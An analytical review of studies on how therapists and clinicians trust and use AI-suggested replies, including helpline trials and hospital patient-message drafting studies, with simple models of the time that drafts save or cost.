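Many counsellors edit drafts to sound more like themselves, but a draft that sounds like them can still follow a school of therapy they don't practise. A cognitive behavioural therapist might want to ask the exhausted carer what went through her mind just before she shouted. A systemic therapist, who looks for the causes of a problem in relationships, might ask who else in the family knows how bad the nights are. Each therapist could find the other's question irrelevant.

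One therapist who tried TheraTrack practises internal family systems, which treats the mind as a set of parts with different roles. The tool's list of approaches did not include hers, and she wanted more than a box marked "Other". For *Navigating the complexity of AI adoption in psychotherapy*, Cecil, Schaffernak and colleagues held focus groups in Germany with 19 therapists, most of them in training, and 13 patients. Participants mostly thought tools that adapt to the user would be easier to adopt, but they disagreed on whether a therapist's approach helps or hinders adoption.

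The hypotheses in the German email trial drew on systemic ideas. This might explain why some counsellors found them ungrounded, but the paper does not compare comments from counsellors with different training.

Clinicians may also trust advice simply because they agree with it. One of the intensive care clinicians said that a recommendation that differed from "what I would personally do" was not useful, and five of the 24 treated their own practice as the standard for judging the software. This is reasonable up to a point, since an experienced clinician's habits reflect a lot of knowledge. But if a tool always suggests what she would have done anyway, its only benefit is saving her time, and it will repeat her mistakes. Adapting drafts to each therapist would probably increase trust without making the drafts any better for clients.

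### Control

Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026), in *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, interviewed 18 American psychotherapists for about an hour each in early 2025. The therapists' trust depended on keeping what the researchers call a "hand on the wheel", which meant deciding what went into the software, reviewing what came out and deleting it afterwards. "I trust myself to be a good prompter," one said. Another trusted a note-taking tool because he could delete the transcript, and said he would distrust it if the company removed that option.

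This resembles the finding that TheraTrack's users trusted their own oversight. But the two studies are not fully independent, because the same university ran both and they share an author. Both also relied on therapists' self-reports, and a therapist may sincerely believe that she reviews everything yet still skim at the end of a long day.

There is even less evidence for letting counsellors control when help appears. CAIA's panels stay closed until a counsellor opens them, because counsellors who helped design the tool did not want it to be intrusive. Steigerwald and colleagues conclude that the participants valued this, but nobody in the trial used a version that opened by itself, and the reported comments are about individual functions. The Indian helpline's copilot also helps only on request. Such a design probably annoys people less, but it can't alert a counsellor to something she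 doesn't know she missed.

Therapists seem to want more control when the stakes are higher. One of Kuang and colleagues' interviewees used AI for efficiency but would not ask ChatGPT to work out what was going wrong for a client: "I rely on people for that." *Mental health practitioners' perceptions and adoption intentions of AI-enabled technologies* (Cecil, Kleine and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 392 German and American practitioners, 60% of whom were psychotherapists in training. On a scale from 1 to 5, their intention to use AI averaged 3.70 for administrative tasks, 3.13 for feedback on their own work, 2.96 for treatment and 2.78 for diagnosis. The practitioners answered in 2023, when 93% had never used AI in their practice, so most were reacting to a short description rather than a tool they knew.

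Suggested replies cut across these categories. A draft that reschedules an appointment is administrative, while one that responds to a client's shame about shouting at her mother is part of the treatment. Judging by the survey, a therapist might happily use the software for the first and resent it for the second, and an average trust score would hide this difference.

### Experience

Clinicians may come to trust a tool by using it. In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice* (2026), therapists used software that gave feedback on their work, combined with repeated practice of particular skills. They rated this combination as more acceptable and more credible afterwards than before, with standardised effects of 2.25 and 1.11 (0.8 conventionally counts as large). But the study had no control group, so the extra practice or the researchers' attention could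 explain some of the change. Few clients took up the automated feedback, because of concerns about AI.

The effect of training is harder to judge. In the survey *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI*, psychiatrists with AI training had a median score of 5 out of 5 for trust in AI's future role, compared with 4 for those without. But people who sign up for AI training are probably keener on AI to begin with. The question was also about whether AI will become an important part of mental health care, which someone could firmly believe without trusting any of AI's output. In the Canadian experiment, psychiatrists who knew more about AI gave its summaries lower ratings, but only four of them rated their familiarity above the midpoint of the scale.

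A clinician can learn the patterns in a tool's suggestions as well as their general quality. After a few months, she may know which parts of its drafts need checking. If the tool picks from a fixed bank of replies, she can get to know most of them.

Experience does not seem to affect trust consistently. The Canadian researchers found little sign that it changed psychiatrists' ratings. In the sepsis study, both of the clinicians who always followed some of the advice were senior doctors, but so were five of the seven who ignored it. Experience may matter more for what clinicians want from a tool. TheraTrack's more experienced users mainly wanted to reach the important information faster, while those with three years' practice or less also used the summaries to check their own thinking. Several therapists worried that beginners would defer to a tidy summary, and Kuang and colleagues heard similar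 fears about trainees. These worries are mostly opinions about other people, and therapists may notice a trainee's weaknesses more readily than their own.

### One error against one good suggestion

During the sepsis study, the software recommended a drug to raise a patient's blood pressure, which one doctor did not think was low. "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI," the doctor said. Steigerwald and colleagues also conclude that errors quickly undermine trust. Both fit algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

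However, neither study measured trust before and after an error, or compared the trust lost through an error with the trust gained from a good suggestion. The doctor's remark is one person's reaction in the moment. The German comments lean negative overall, but excluding the network graph, 24 were positive and 19 negative. People may also be more likely to write down a fault than a success.

The Canadian experiment came closer to testing whether an error damages trust. Psychiatrists saw a correct recommendation, then a wrong one, then another correct one. If the error did damage their trust, they might have rated the second correct recommendation lower than the first. But the published averages combine the two correct ratings, and even separate figures would not have settled the question, because the recommendations were different.

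There is still good reason to expect errors to affect trust more than good drafts do, even if the clinician is perfectly rational. Suppose a therapist thinks her new tool is equally likely to be a good one, which writes 2 bad drafts in every 100, or a poor one, which writes 20. A good draft is weak evidence, because both tools write mostly good drafts. By Bayes' rule, it raises her confidence that she has the good tool from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80), or 55%. A bad draft is ten times as likely to come from the poor tool, so it lowers her confidence from 50% to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or 9%. She would then need 12 good drafts in a row to get back above 50%.

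A bad draft lowers trust more than a good one raises it because bad drafts are rare. A therapist who expects most drafts to be useless would be surprised by a good one, which could raise her trust more than another bad one would lower it. This may partly explain why sceptics sometimes warm to a tool once they try it.

The sum also counts all bad drafts equally, which no clinician would. A clinician might forgive a tool for repeating a stock phrase, but if it missed one hint that a client was suicidal, she could reasonably stop trusting it on anything to do with risk.

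## Does trust in suggestions make clinicians answer faster?

Participants in a test of the University of Washington platform answered faster with suggested replies, but the study can't show that trust was the reason. Kearns and colleagues ran the test in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, with software that picks from prewritten replies. When they published it in January 2024, they linked trust to faster answers. The link is plausible, because a clinician who trusts a suggestion can send it after a quick read, while one who doubts it has to check it or write her own.

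### How the Washington platform works

The platform helps nurses and other clinicians deliver problem-solving therapy to people who look after a relative. In this therapy, a client chooses a symptom to work on, sets a goal and tries a solution until the next session. The steps come in a fixed order, so software can predict what the clinician needs to say next more easily than in an open conversation.

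If the woman who shouted at her mother writes to the service, the software scans her message for symptoms it is trained to recognise, such as stress or disturbed sleep. It stores them with her name and any earlier goals, and estimates how she feels.

The clinician sees a checklist of the therapy's steps beside the conversation, with completed steps ticked. The software works down the list and suggests replies for the current step, but she can click on another step if the conversation has moved on. Kearns (2023), in *Enhancing Empathy in Text-Based Teletherapy with Emotional State Inference*, explains that the team added the checklist because users of an earlier version ran their sessions in very different ways, which made the software's suggestions worse and slowed people down.

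The software suggests goals using a knowledge graph, a database of linked items. Specialists entered 12 symptoms, 23 goals and 21 solutions, and linked each symptom to the goals that address it and each goal to the solutions that might achieve it. The software can follow these links from "disturbed sleep" to a goal and then to something the client could try that week.

Most of the replies are templates with gaps. "Earlier you mentioned that you were [symptom]" becomes "Earlier you mentioned that you were worried".

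The clinician also adds an empathetic sentence to each message. Usually a stock phrase such as "Got it" is enough. But at two points in the session the client answers an open question, and a language model ranks 78 prewritten empathetic replies by how well they fit her message and probable feelings. The clinician picks one and can edit it.

### Nine seconds a message

Kearns and colleagues analysed sessions by 20 people, 11 of them trainees in clinical psychology or psychiatry and nine of them nurses without extensive mental health training. They lost the data of nine other participants because a communications company automatically deleted messages after seven days.

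Each participant held two mock sessions with a researcher who played a carer, once with stress and once with poor sleep. The software ranked the replies in one session and listed them in random order in the other. On average, participants took 31.26 seconds per message with the random list and 22.09 seconds with the ranked one, a reduction of 29.34%.

| Messages | Participants | Random list (seconds) | Ranked list (seconds) | Reduction | p-value |
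|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All 20 | 31.3 | 22.1 | 29% | 0.002 |
| All | 11 trainees | 30.5 | 22.5 | 26% | 0.049 |
| All | 9 nurses | 32.1 | 21.5 | 33% | 0.027 |
| Two empathic turns | All 20 | 46.5 | 35.8 | 23% | 0.082 |
| Two empathic turns | 11 trainees | 49.4 | 40.2 | 19% | 0.339 |
| Two empathic turns | 9 nurses | 43.0 | 30.4 | 29% | 0.089 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the ranking had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The nurses gained slightly more than the trainees, but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.577).

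On the two empathic turns, where the software ranked the 78 replies, participants saved 10.7 seconds, more than the overall average. The saving was not statistically significant, but the times varied too much for a study of 20 people to show whether the ranking saved time.

The benefit was clearer in which replies participants chose. The abstract reports that the AI "tripled" empathic accuracy, meaning how often people picked the reply that the research team considered correct. Each person made two such choices, or 40 in total with each list. With the random list, 12 people got neither right, seven got one right and one got both, which makes 9 correct choices (22.5%). With the ranked list, two people got neither right, nine got one and nine got both, which makes 27 (67.5%).

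This measures agreement with the research team, and no real client judged the replies. With the random list, participants answered "I'm sorry to hear that" in 18 of the 40 cases. The team counted that reply as wrong because it could follow almost any bad news, though many clients would probably be content with it.

Participants almost certainly did not read the whole random list. If the replies average 12 words, the list contains more than 900 words and takes about four minutes to read, but participants answered after 47 seconds. Many seem to have settled for a safe phrase. The ranked list helped them find a more specific reply in less time than they had spent finding a vague one in the random list, so the time saved understates the benefit.

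Most of the time saved must have come from parts of the session other than the two empathic turns. The checklist for a first session has 17 steps. If each took one message, participants saved about 156 seconds per session, only 21 of them on the empathic turns. The software was probably most useful for finding the next line of a fixed protocol, which requires much less trust than using it to choose what to say to someone in distress.

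Participants may also have saved some time because the AI removed a decision. The random list mixed goals for several symptoms, and 60% of participants' choices from it were correct. The AI showed only goals that matched the client's symptom, so all of their choices were correct. Without this help, trainees chose correctly less often than nurses (55% against 67%), apparently because some trainees strongly disliked certain goals, such as keeping a journal. A "wrong" choice could therefore be a professional disagreement, which participants could not express in the AI version.

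### Was trust the reason?

In interviews after the sessions, participants said they could respond faster when they trusted the suggestions to be relevant and when they knew the bank of replies. Kearns and colleagues took this as a sign that better software would save more time.

There is little evidence that trust makes clinicians answer faster. Participants did not rate their trust, and none of the main interview questions mentioned it. The moderator asked what participants thought of the AI feature, and Kearns sorted the answers into themes. One participant found it "quicker to find a response", and a psychologist "felt safer" choosing from replies that the AI had screened. But no participant quoted in the dissertation says that trusting the software made them faster.

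Ranking replies can save clinicians time even if they don't trust the software. Suppose the best reply is third on the ranked list and fortieth on the random one. A clinician who distrusts the software but reads from the top will still find that reply sooner on the ranked list. If she trusts the software, she may stop there instead of reading on to look for a better one. So an accurate tool could increase both trust and speed, and the two would be correlated even if trust itself saved almost no time.

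Familiarity could also save time by itself. A clinician who has used a prewritten reply ten times recognises it from its first few words and only has to decide whether it fits. Generated drafts don't become familiar in this way, because their wording is new each time. Even if familiarity explains much of the speed in Washington, it may not help clinicians who use newer tools that generate drafts.

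More trust may not always make clinicians faster. Suppose a therapist would need 90 seconds to write her own reply. If she has no trust in the tool, she ignores the draft and still takes 90 seconds. If she trusts it completely, she reads the draft for 15 seconds and sends it. But if she half trusts it, she might read it for 15 seconds, check it against the conversation for 40 and rewrite the parts she dislikes for 45. That takes 100 seconds, 10 more than if she had ignored the draft. Something similar may happen in general medical messaging, where *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that extra reading time roughly cancelled the time saved in writing.

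Another problem with the Washington study is that it compared a sorted list of replies with a shuffled list of 78, whereas clinicians normally type their replies. The study shows that the sorted list is faster than the shuffled one, but not that either is faster than typing, and a short sympathetic sentence may take less time to type than to find.

*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), an experiment outside health care, did include typing. People answering emails on a phone took an average of 3.20 minutes without AI, 2.95 minutes with sentence-by-sentence help, and 2.03 minutes when AI drafted the whole message, 37% less than without AI. Complete drafts can therefore save time, at least when the writer is not replying to a distressed client.

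Claims about mental health services are harder to check. Koko, an online peer support service, briefly let its users answer each other with drafts from GPT-3, an early language model. According to Gizmodo, Koko co-founder Rob Morris tweeted that response times "went down 50%, to well under a minute". The users were peer supporters, not clinicians, and could choose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts mostly for posts that were easy to answer. Koko's later account of the experiment, *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), mentions better ratings but not speed. On the Indian helpline, most survey respondents felt more efficient, but Pham and colleagues did not time them.

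To isolate the effect of trust on speed, researchers would have to vary trust while keeping the suggestions the same. They could have an expert panel review the tool, then show half of the clinicians the panel's praise and the other half its criticisms. Everyone would answer the same simulated clients with the same drafts. Researchers would compare the two groups' trust using a questionnaire and their speed using the software's log. Repeating the test with a less accurate tool would separate the effect of trust from that of good drafts, and asking some clinicians to type from scratch would show whether the tool saves time at all. A few drafts should contain a serious error, because time saved by missing one is not a real gain.

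### The Dutch helpline trial

Salmi and colleagues ran their Dutch trial in real chats on a suicide prevention helpline, where a quick answer matters more. The software looked for similar moments in past chats by converting the current conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing it with 91,252 embeddings from 3,816 earlier chats. For each suggestion, counsellors could read the three messages that had led up to it in the earlier chat and judge whether that situation was similar to their own.

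The researchers had tried the idea before in *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 24 interns, volunteers and trainees rated a prototype no more useful than having no help. The study did not test speed, because each reply had a fixed two-minute window.

The full trial needed 74 counsellors, based on a power analysis. Although 73 signed up, only 48 completed any questionnaires, 27 with access to the tool and 21 without. The paper does not report how many were volunteers. After each of up to ten shifts, the counsellors rated the statement "I was able to handle difficult situations during this shift" from 1 to 10. This rating was the main outcome and measured self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what a task requires.

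Counsellors with the tool rated themselves 7.54 on average, and those without it 7.9. The difference was not significant (p = 0.36), so there is no sign that the tool made counsellors more confident. But each rating covered a whole shift, in which a counsellor may have opened the tool only once, so the ratings could miss an effect. Counsellors with access also filled in fewer questionnaires each (an average of 2.7, against 4.4), which makes their score less reliable.

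In their abstract, Salmi and colleagues report a "marginally lower response time" for counsellors who used the tool. Response times were 43.8 seconds with the tool and 47.3 seconds in regular conversations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.32). They conclude that the tool caused no delay, but the result is too uncertain to show that. Because response times varied so much, a study would need well over 500 conversations in each group to reliably detect a real difference of 3.5 seconds.

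The comparison also seems to lose the benefit of randomisation, because it is between chats where counsellors chose to use the tool and regular chats. If counsellors opened it when they were stuck, they would have replied slowly anyway, so a near-normal average reply time could mean that the tool helped. The same average could mean that it had no effect if they opened it when they had time to experiment.

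Counsellors often opened the tool too late for it to help, and even a very useful suggestion would have had little effect on the average response time. That time appears to be averaged over the whole chat, so one reply that arrives 30 seconds sooner in a chat with 40 replies would lower it by less than a second. Long messages from clients also led to long suggestions, which took longer to read, so the tool may have been slowest to use when clients had the most to say.

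Conversations in which counsellors used the tool lasted 66.2 minutes on average, compared with 52.2 for regular ones. Salmi and colleagues think counsellors may have turned to it in difficult chats or when they were mentally tired. This could be true, but chance would produce almost the same gap.

If counsellors opened the tool at random moments, a 100-minute chat would be twice as likely to include an opening as a 50-minute one, so chats with an opening would be longer than average. Their expected length would be the ordinary mean plus the variance divided by the mean. Regular chats had a mean of 52.2 minutes and a standard deviation of 26.4, which gives 52.2 + 26.4²/52.2, or 65.6 minutes. Chats in which counsellors opened the tool were only about half a minute longer than that on average, so their length is almost no evidence that counsellors saved the tool for hard chats.

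### Seconds saved and days waited

Kearns and colleagues hoped that faster responses would make asynchronous messaging feel more immediate to clients. But they measured drafting time, which is usually a tiny part of the time clients wait for a reply. In the interviews, one person described the usual experience as "not getting a response for a day or two later". Saving nine seconds of drafting shortens a one-day wait by about 0.01%.

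Generated drafts could save far more than nine seconds, because therapists often write at length. In *A mixed-method process evaluation of guided online cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, a therapist spent an average of 21 minutes on written feedback for each session. If drafts cut that time by a third, a therapist who writes to 30 clients a week would save three and a half hours.

In a trial published in October 2026, a language model wrote feedback for some clients on an online course (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*). Before clients received these messages, a licensed psychologist reviewed every one and changed none of them. This may have saved a lot of time, since human feedback usually takes about 20 minutes per client per week, but the paper doesn't report how long the reviews took.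 The lack of changes also doesn't show that the psychologist trusted the drafts.

Clients in this trial would not have received feedback any sooner, because the AI-drafted messages followed the same weekly schedule as the human ones. Other services promise a reply within a set time. *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy* describes an online treatment in which clients could expect a reply within 24 hours. Even there, a faster draft makes little difference if the therapist opens her messages only once a day.

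When messages queue, saving a few seconds on each one can shorten the average turnaround by minutes. Suppose one counsellor answers a shared inbox all day. Nine messages arrive per hour at random times, and each takes her six minutes on average, so she could handle ten an hour. In the standard model of a single queue, the average turnaround is one hour divided by the difference between these two numbers, which is 1/(10 − 9), or one hour. If a tool saves her nine seconds per message, she can handle 10.26 an hour, and the average turnaround falls by about 12 minutes, to 1/(10.26 − 9) hours, or about 48 minutes.

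The effect is so large because the counsellor has almost no spare time. Each message delays all the ones behind it, so every second she saves shortens the wait for several clients. If she received only five messages an hour, the same nine seconds would shorten the average turnaround from 12 minutes to about 11 and a half. If the service used the saved time to take on more clients until she was as busy as before, more people would get help, but each would wait about as long as clients do now.

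How much time clinicians could save depends on the service. *Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions* found that therapists spent an average of about 215 minutes on each client over a guided online treatment, with a range of 46 to 1,198 minutes, so a service at the lower end has little time left to save. The full Washington platform lets a clinician switch between clients while waiting for their answers, which could free more time, but participants in the mock sessions had only one client.

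A suggested reply could also shorten the wait if it stops clinicians from putting off their answer. One clinical psychologist in the Washington study reported putting off replies because of "having to think of the right thing to say", and wanted the software to help answer emails faster, "especially to crises". Suppose a therapist opens the carer's message at nine, can't think how to respond to the shouting, and leaves it until her last appointment ends at five. If a draft gets her started at nine, the carer gets a reply eight hours sooner, even if writing it takes just as long.

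A clinician may not need to trust a draft very much for it to help her start a reply. Even a clumsy opening line can help her see what she would rather say. Similarly, counsellors in the German email trial by Steigerwald and colleagues found the advice on method useful for getting started. Getting help when she is stuck would matter more than trusting the draft. Salmi and colleagues propose that their tool could offer a suggestion when a counsellor has done nothing for a while. A psychologist in the Washington study imagined a pop-up like the old paper clip in Microsoft Word, with the text "Do you need some help?"

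Neither the Washington study nor the Dutch trial measured postponement. A service could do so by recording when a clinician first opens each message, starts to write and sends the reply, then comparing weeks with and without the tool. It would also have to look at the reasons for delays, because some therapists wait so they can talk to a supervisor first. If a draft led them to skip that conversation, the client could get a faster but worse answer.

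## Why do time savings often vanish with real patient messages?

Many hospitals log when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, so they have far more detailed data on drafting than mental health services do. But the data come from general medical messages, which patients send through a portal (a website or app linked to their health record), usually about prescriptions, test results, forms or symptoms. Few resemble the carer's message about shouting at her mother.

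The hospitals are interested in generated drafts because patients send so many messages. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patient-written messages increased by 153% between 2020 and 2025. Office visits also rose, so the messages seem to have added to clinicians' work instead of replacing some of it.

### How hospitals count a used draft

In the Stanford system described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), one language model sorted each incoming message into general questions, results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply using instructions for that category, the message, some facts from the patient's record and the last clinic note. The clinician saw the draft with the message and clicked either "start with draft" or "start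 blank reply".

A similar system in San Diego typically produced drafts in less than a minute, usually before anyone opened the message. So unlike counsellors on the Indian helpline, clinicians did not have to wait for them.

Researchers count a draft as used if the clinician clicks "start with draft", and they use the same click to separate reading time from writing time. Reading time runs from when she last opened the message to the click, and includes any time she spends reading the draft, looking up a test result or thinking. Writing time runs from the click until she sends the reply.

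Clicking to start with the draft is a crude measure of reliance on it. A clinician who then deletes the whole draft counts as a user, but one who starts with a blank reply and borrows an idea from the draft does not.

### Stanford, San Diego and Groningen

Garcia and colleagues studied 162 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology in the summer of 2023. They compared five weeks with AI drafts to five weeks before, with no control group. On average, clinicians used 20% of the drafts available to them. That average counts each clinician equally, however many messages they answered. Across all drafts, clinicians used about 14%. A quarter of the messages they answered had no draft, so about 11% of all replies started from one.

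The average reply took 11.8 seconds longer than before, but the change was not significant (p = 0.19). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 6 seconds faster to 29 seconds slower. So few replies started from a draft that the study could easily have missed a benefit. Even if every used draft had saved a minute, the average over all replies would have fallen by only six or seven seconds.

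Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, ran a stronger test at UC San Diego, also in 2023. They randomly assigned 25 primary care physicians to get drafts immediately and another 27 to get them three weeks later. Seventy colleagues who had not volunteered were a second comparison group. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but that could easily be due to chance.

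Before the trial, the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing. From that baseline, the changes would add about six seconds of reading and save about four seconds of writing. The physicians sent longer replies in roughly the same time, and the extra length might be detail and kindness or just padding.

The size of the increase in reading time is uncertain (95% confidence interval 5% to 41%). Median reading time also rose in the waiting group, from 25 to 29 seconds, before they received any drafts. The analysis accounts for changes that affected everyone, but not for changes that affected only the volunteers, who may have read more carefully because they knew they were in a study.

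One of the San Diego examples shows why a well-written draft may save little time. A patient had written about knee and elbow pain, and the draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician doubted an X-ray would show much and preferred to examine the patient first. Most of the work was deciding what to do about the elbow. She kept the draft's opening sentence, about the knee getting better, and wrote the rest herself.

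In the Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. They started with the AI draft in 58% of cases, far more often than at Stanford. But in most of those replies, they seem to have kept less than a tenth of the draft's wording. The table gives median times, so the reading and writing times do not add up to the total.

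| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| Started with the draft, kept less than 10% | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
| Started with the draft, kept 10% or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |

When clinicians kept a reasonable part of the draft, they spent 14 seconds less writing but 19 seconds more reading. The four-second difference in total time was not significant (p = 0.69). When they discarded most of the draft, they spent more time on both reading and writing than when they started with a blank reply.

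The 10% threshold is less reliable than it looks. The researchers used BLEU-1, which compares only single words, and the replies in the middle row had a median score of 0.01. The same replies had a median of 0.58 on ROUGE-1, which also measures shared words. Both scores seem unlikely to be right for texts of similar length, so some of these clinicians may have kept more of the draft than the label suggests.

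The clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so the rows contain different messages. Even for a "blank" reply, the draft was still on the screen, and the clinician may have read it before rejecting it. The Dutch figures therefore show how clinicians spent their time with the tool, but not whether they would have been faster without it.

All three hospitals used GPT-4. Groningen instructed it not to give medical advice so that its use would comply with European medical device rules. Current models are much better, so these results are best treated as historical. The low use and heavy editing may reflect the quality of the drafts at the time, but clinicians would still need time to read even excellent drafts.

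### Who uses drafts, and who saves time?

Reviews of research up to 2025 find a similar pattern. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of generated drafts, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live trials, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

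*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes one live study in which use of the drafts was 12% and another in which it rose from 17.5% to 35.8%. The second study began with 27 physicians and had added 17 nurses by the time of the higher figure, so the rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with minimal or no edits.

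That second study is one of the few to include psychiatry, but the review's figures combine psychiatry with primary care, dermatology and oncology. The Groningen study had only three psychiatric messages. Clinicians started all three replies from the draft but kept almost none of its text. Three messages are too few to draw any conclusion about how long psychiatric replies take.

Using more drafts does not always save more time. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) followed 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties for about a year. Clinicians used 43% of drafts, and scheduling staff used 33%. Yet using a draft saved clinicians only about 3 seconds per message, compared with 23 for support staff. Support staff probably answer more routine questions, which need less checking. A therapist's replies are more like the clinicians' and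 need more checking, though those about appointment changes might be as easy as the support staff's.

Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarises a retrospective study in which turnaround time rose when clinicians adopted an AI drafting tool, but replies were faster when they used it. After-hours work did not fall.

Both results can hold if clinicians use drafts mainly for easy messages. Suppose a doctor takes 60 seconds to answer an easy message and 180 to answer a hard one. With the tool, she spends 15 seconds reading a draft for every message. She uses the drafts only for easy messages, where they save her 10 seconds of writing. Easy replies now take 65 seconds and hard ones 195. Replies that use a draft look three times as fast as those that don't, even though the tool has slowed her down on both. The same could happen with turnaround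 time if she answers the easy messages first.

Yesil (2026) concludes in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* that drafts can slow communication unless clinicians actively engage with them. This may be true, but a hospital should be careful about acting on it, because the doctor in the example might spend even longer correcting drafts if she also used them for hard messages.

It is less surprising that after-hours work did not fall. *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use*, a study of Canadian hospital clinics that included mental health, found that patients sent a higher proportion of their messages in the evening and that staff answered many outside clinic hours. Clinicians who catch up on messages at night will probably still do so if each one takes ten seconds less.

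### A model of the time

A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows how a tool can provide many usable drafts and still take more time than it saves.

Time per message = r + e·t + i·w

Here, r is the time the clinician spends reading and checking the draft, e is the share of drafts she edits, and t is how long an edit takes. She ignores a share i of the drafts and writes those replies herself, which takes time w. She sends the remaining drafts unchanged. The model leaves out the time she spends reading the patient's message, because she has to read it anyway.

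Suppose a clinician takes 90 seconds to write a reply unaided and 25 seconds to check a draft. She edits 30% of drafts, at 40 seconds each, and ignores half, writing those replies herself. Her average is 25 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 90, or 82 seconds, so the tool saves her 8 seconds per message. If checking takes 35 seconds instead, her average is 92 seconds and the tool adds 2 seconds per message. She breaks even when checking takes 33 seconds.

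Savings vanish easily because the clinician spends time checking every draft but saves time only on those she uses. If she used about 14% of drafts, the rate at Stanford, she would have to check each draft in 13 seconds to break even, even if the ones she used needed no editing. One of the San Diego drafts was 160 words long, which would take 40 seconds just to read at 240 words a minute.

This may also be why AI saves more time on clinical notes. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 17 studies that counted the time clinicians spent editing. Sixteen found that documentation took less time, while the one study of inbox messages found no significant change. A clinician can check a note against her memory of the visit, but a reply often requires a decision that nobody has made yet, such as whether to X-ray an elbow.

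#### Where trust comes in

If the clinician trusts the drafts more, she may check them faster and ignore fewer of them. If she spends 10 seconds checking each draft and ignores 20% of them, her average falls to 40 seconds, less than half the time she would need without the tool. Of the 42 seconds she saves compared with the first example, 27 come from ignoring fewer drafts and 15 from checking them faster.

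Saving the 15 seconds is risky because the clinician might have used them to notice a wrong dose or a hint of suicidal thoughts. Saving the 27 seconds is safe only if the drafts have improved enough to justify using them more often. If the drafts have not improved and she just trusts them more, she will also send some that she should have rejected.

The hospital studies did not test this part of the model. The Groningen researchers say they did not measure trust, and the Stanford and San Diego surveys covered related matters, such as whether clinicians would recommend the tool. The closest evidence concerns medical documents. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 regular users of generative AI reported checking about 70% of its output line by line, and those who trusted its accuracy more checked less. Nearly two thirds had encountered at least one clinically relevant error. The data are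 self-reported and the analysis of trust was exploratory, but the results fit the idea that people save time by checking less.

If the tool's faults are predictable, a clinician can save checking time more safely by learning which kinds of message it handles badly and not reading those drafts. If she can identify the half she would have ignored, she spends 25 seconds only on each of the others. Her average falls from 82 seconds to about 70, and she still checks everything she sends as carefully as before.

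#### Better drafts

Better drafts would reduce editing and give clinicians less reason to ignore them. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages, measuring how much of the clinician's reply the draft contained and how much of the draft the clinician would have to delete. On one set of real patient messages, drafts from small models without special training covered 26% of what the clinician wanted to say, but only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinician's reply, so most of the drafted text would have to be deleted.

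JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the best models in the study reduced expected editing by 25–26%. However, the researchers did not time anyone, and their measure assumes that a clinician would edit every draft until it matched the reply she would have written herself. The measure probably overstates the editing, because she would often accept a draft that is less elegant or even slightly different in meaning.

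The models had particular trouble asking patients for more information the way clinicians did. On the Indian helpline, the problem was more often the opposite, and counsellors cut questions from the drafts. A model that learned from medical replies when to ask a question could therefore be a poor guide for a counsellor.

Preventing frequent edits can save more time than preventing slow ones. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but physicians edited scheduling details so often that these edits took more time in total. A tool with better access to the appointment calendar might therefore save more time than one with better medical reasoning.

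Hospitals can also run their own models. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages from cancer patients. They thought drafts from two hospital-managed systems were better and would need less editing than drafts from the health record software. But these were impressions, and a draft that looks easy to edit may still take a long time to check.

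When replies take longer to write, clinicians can spend more time checking drafts and still save time. Suppose a therapist needs ten minutes to write an email. She ignores half the drafts, edits another 30% for a little over three minutes each, and sends the rest unchanged. She would save time overall only if checking took less than four minutes per draft on average. She might need most of that, since she has to compare each draft with months of correspondence as well as the latest message.

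### Why work can feel lighter without being shorter

At Stanford, clinicians' average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their work exhaustion from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may take less mental effort than writing, even if it takes as long. One clinician said the drafts helped with the "translation" of medical understanding into language for patients.

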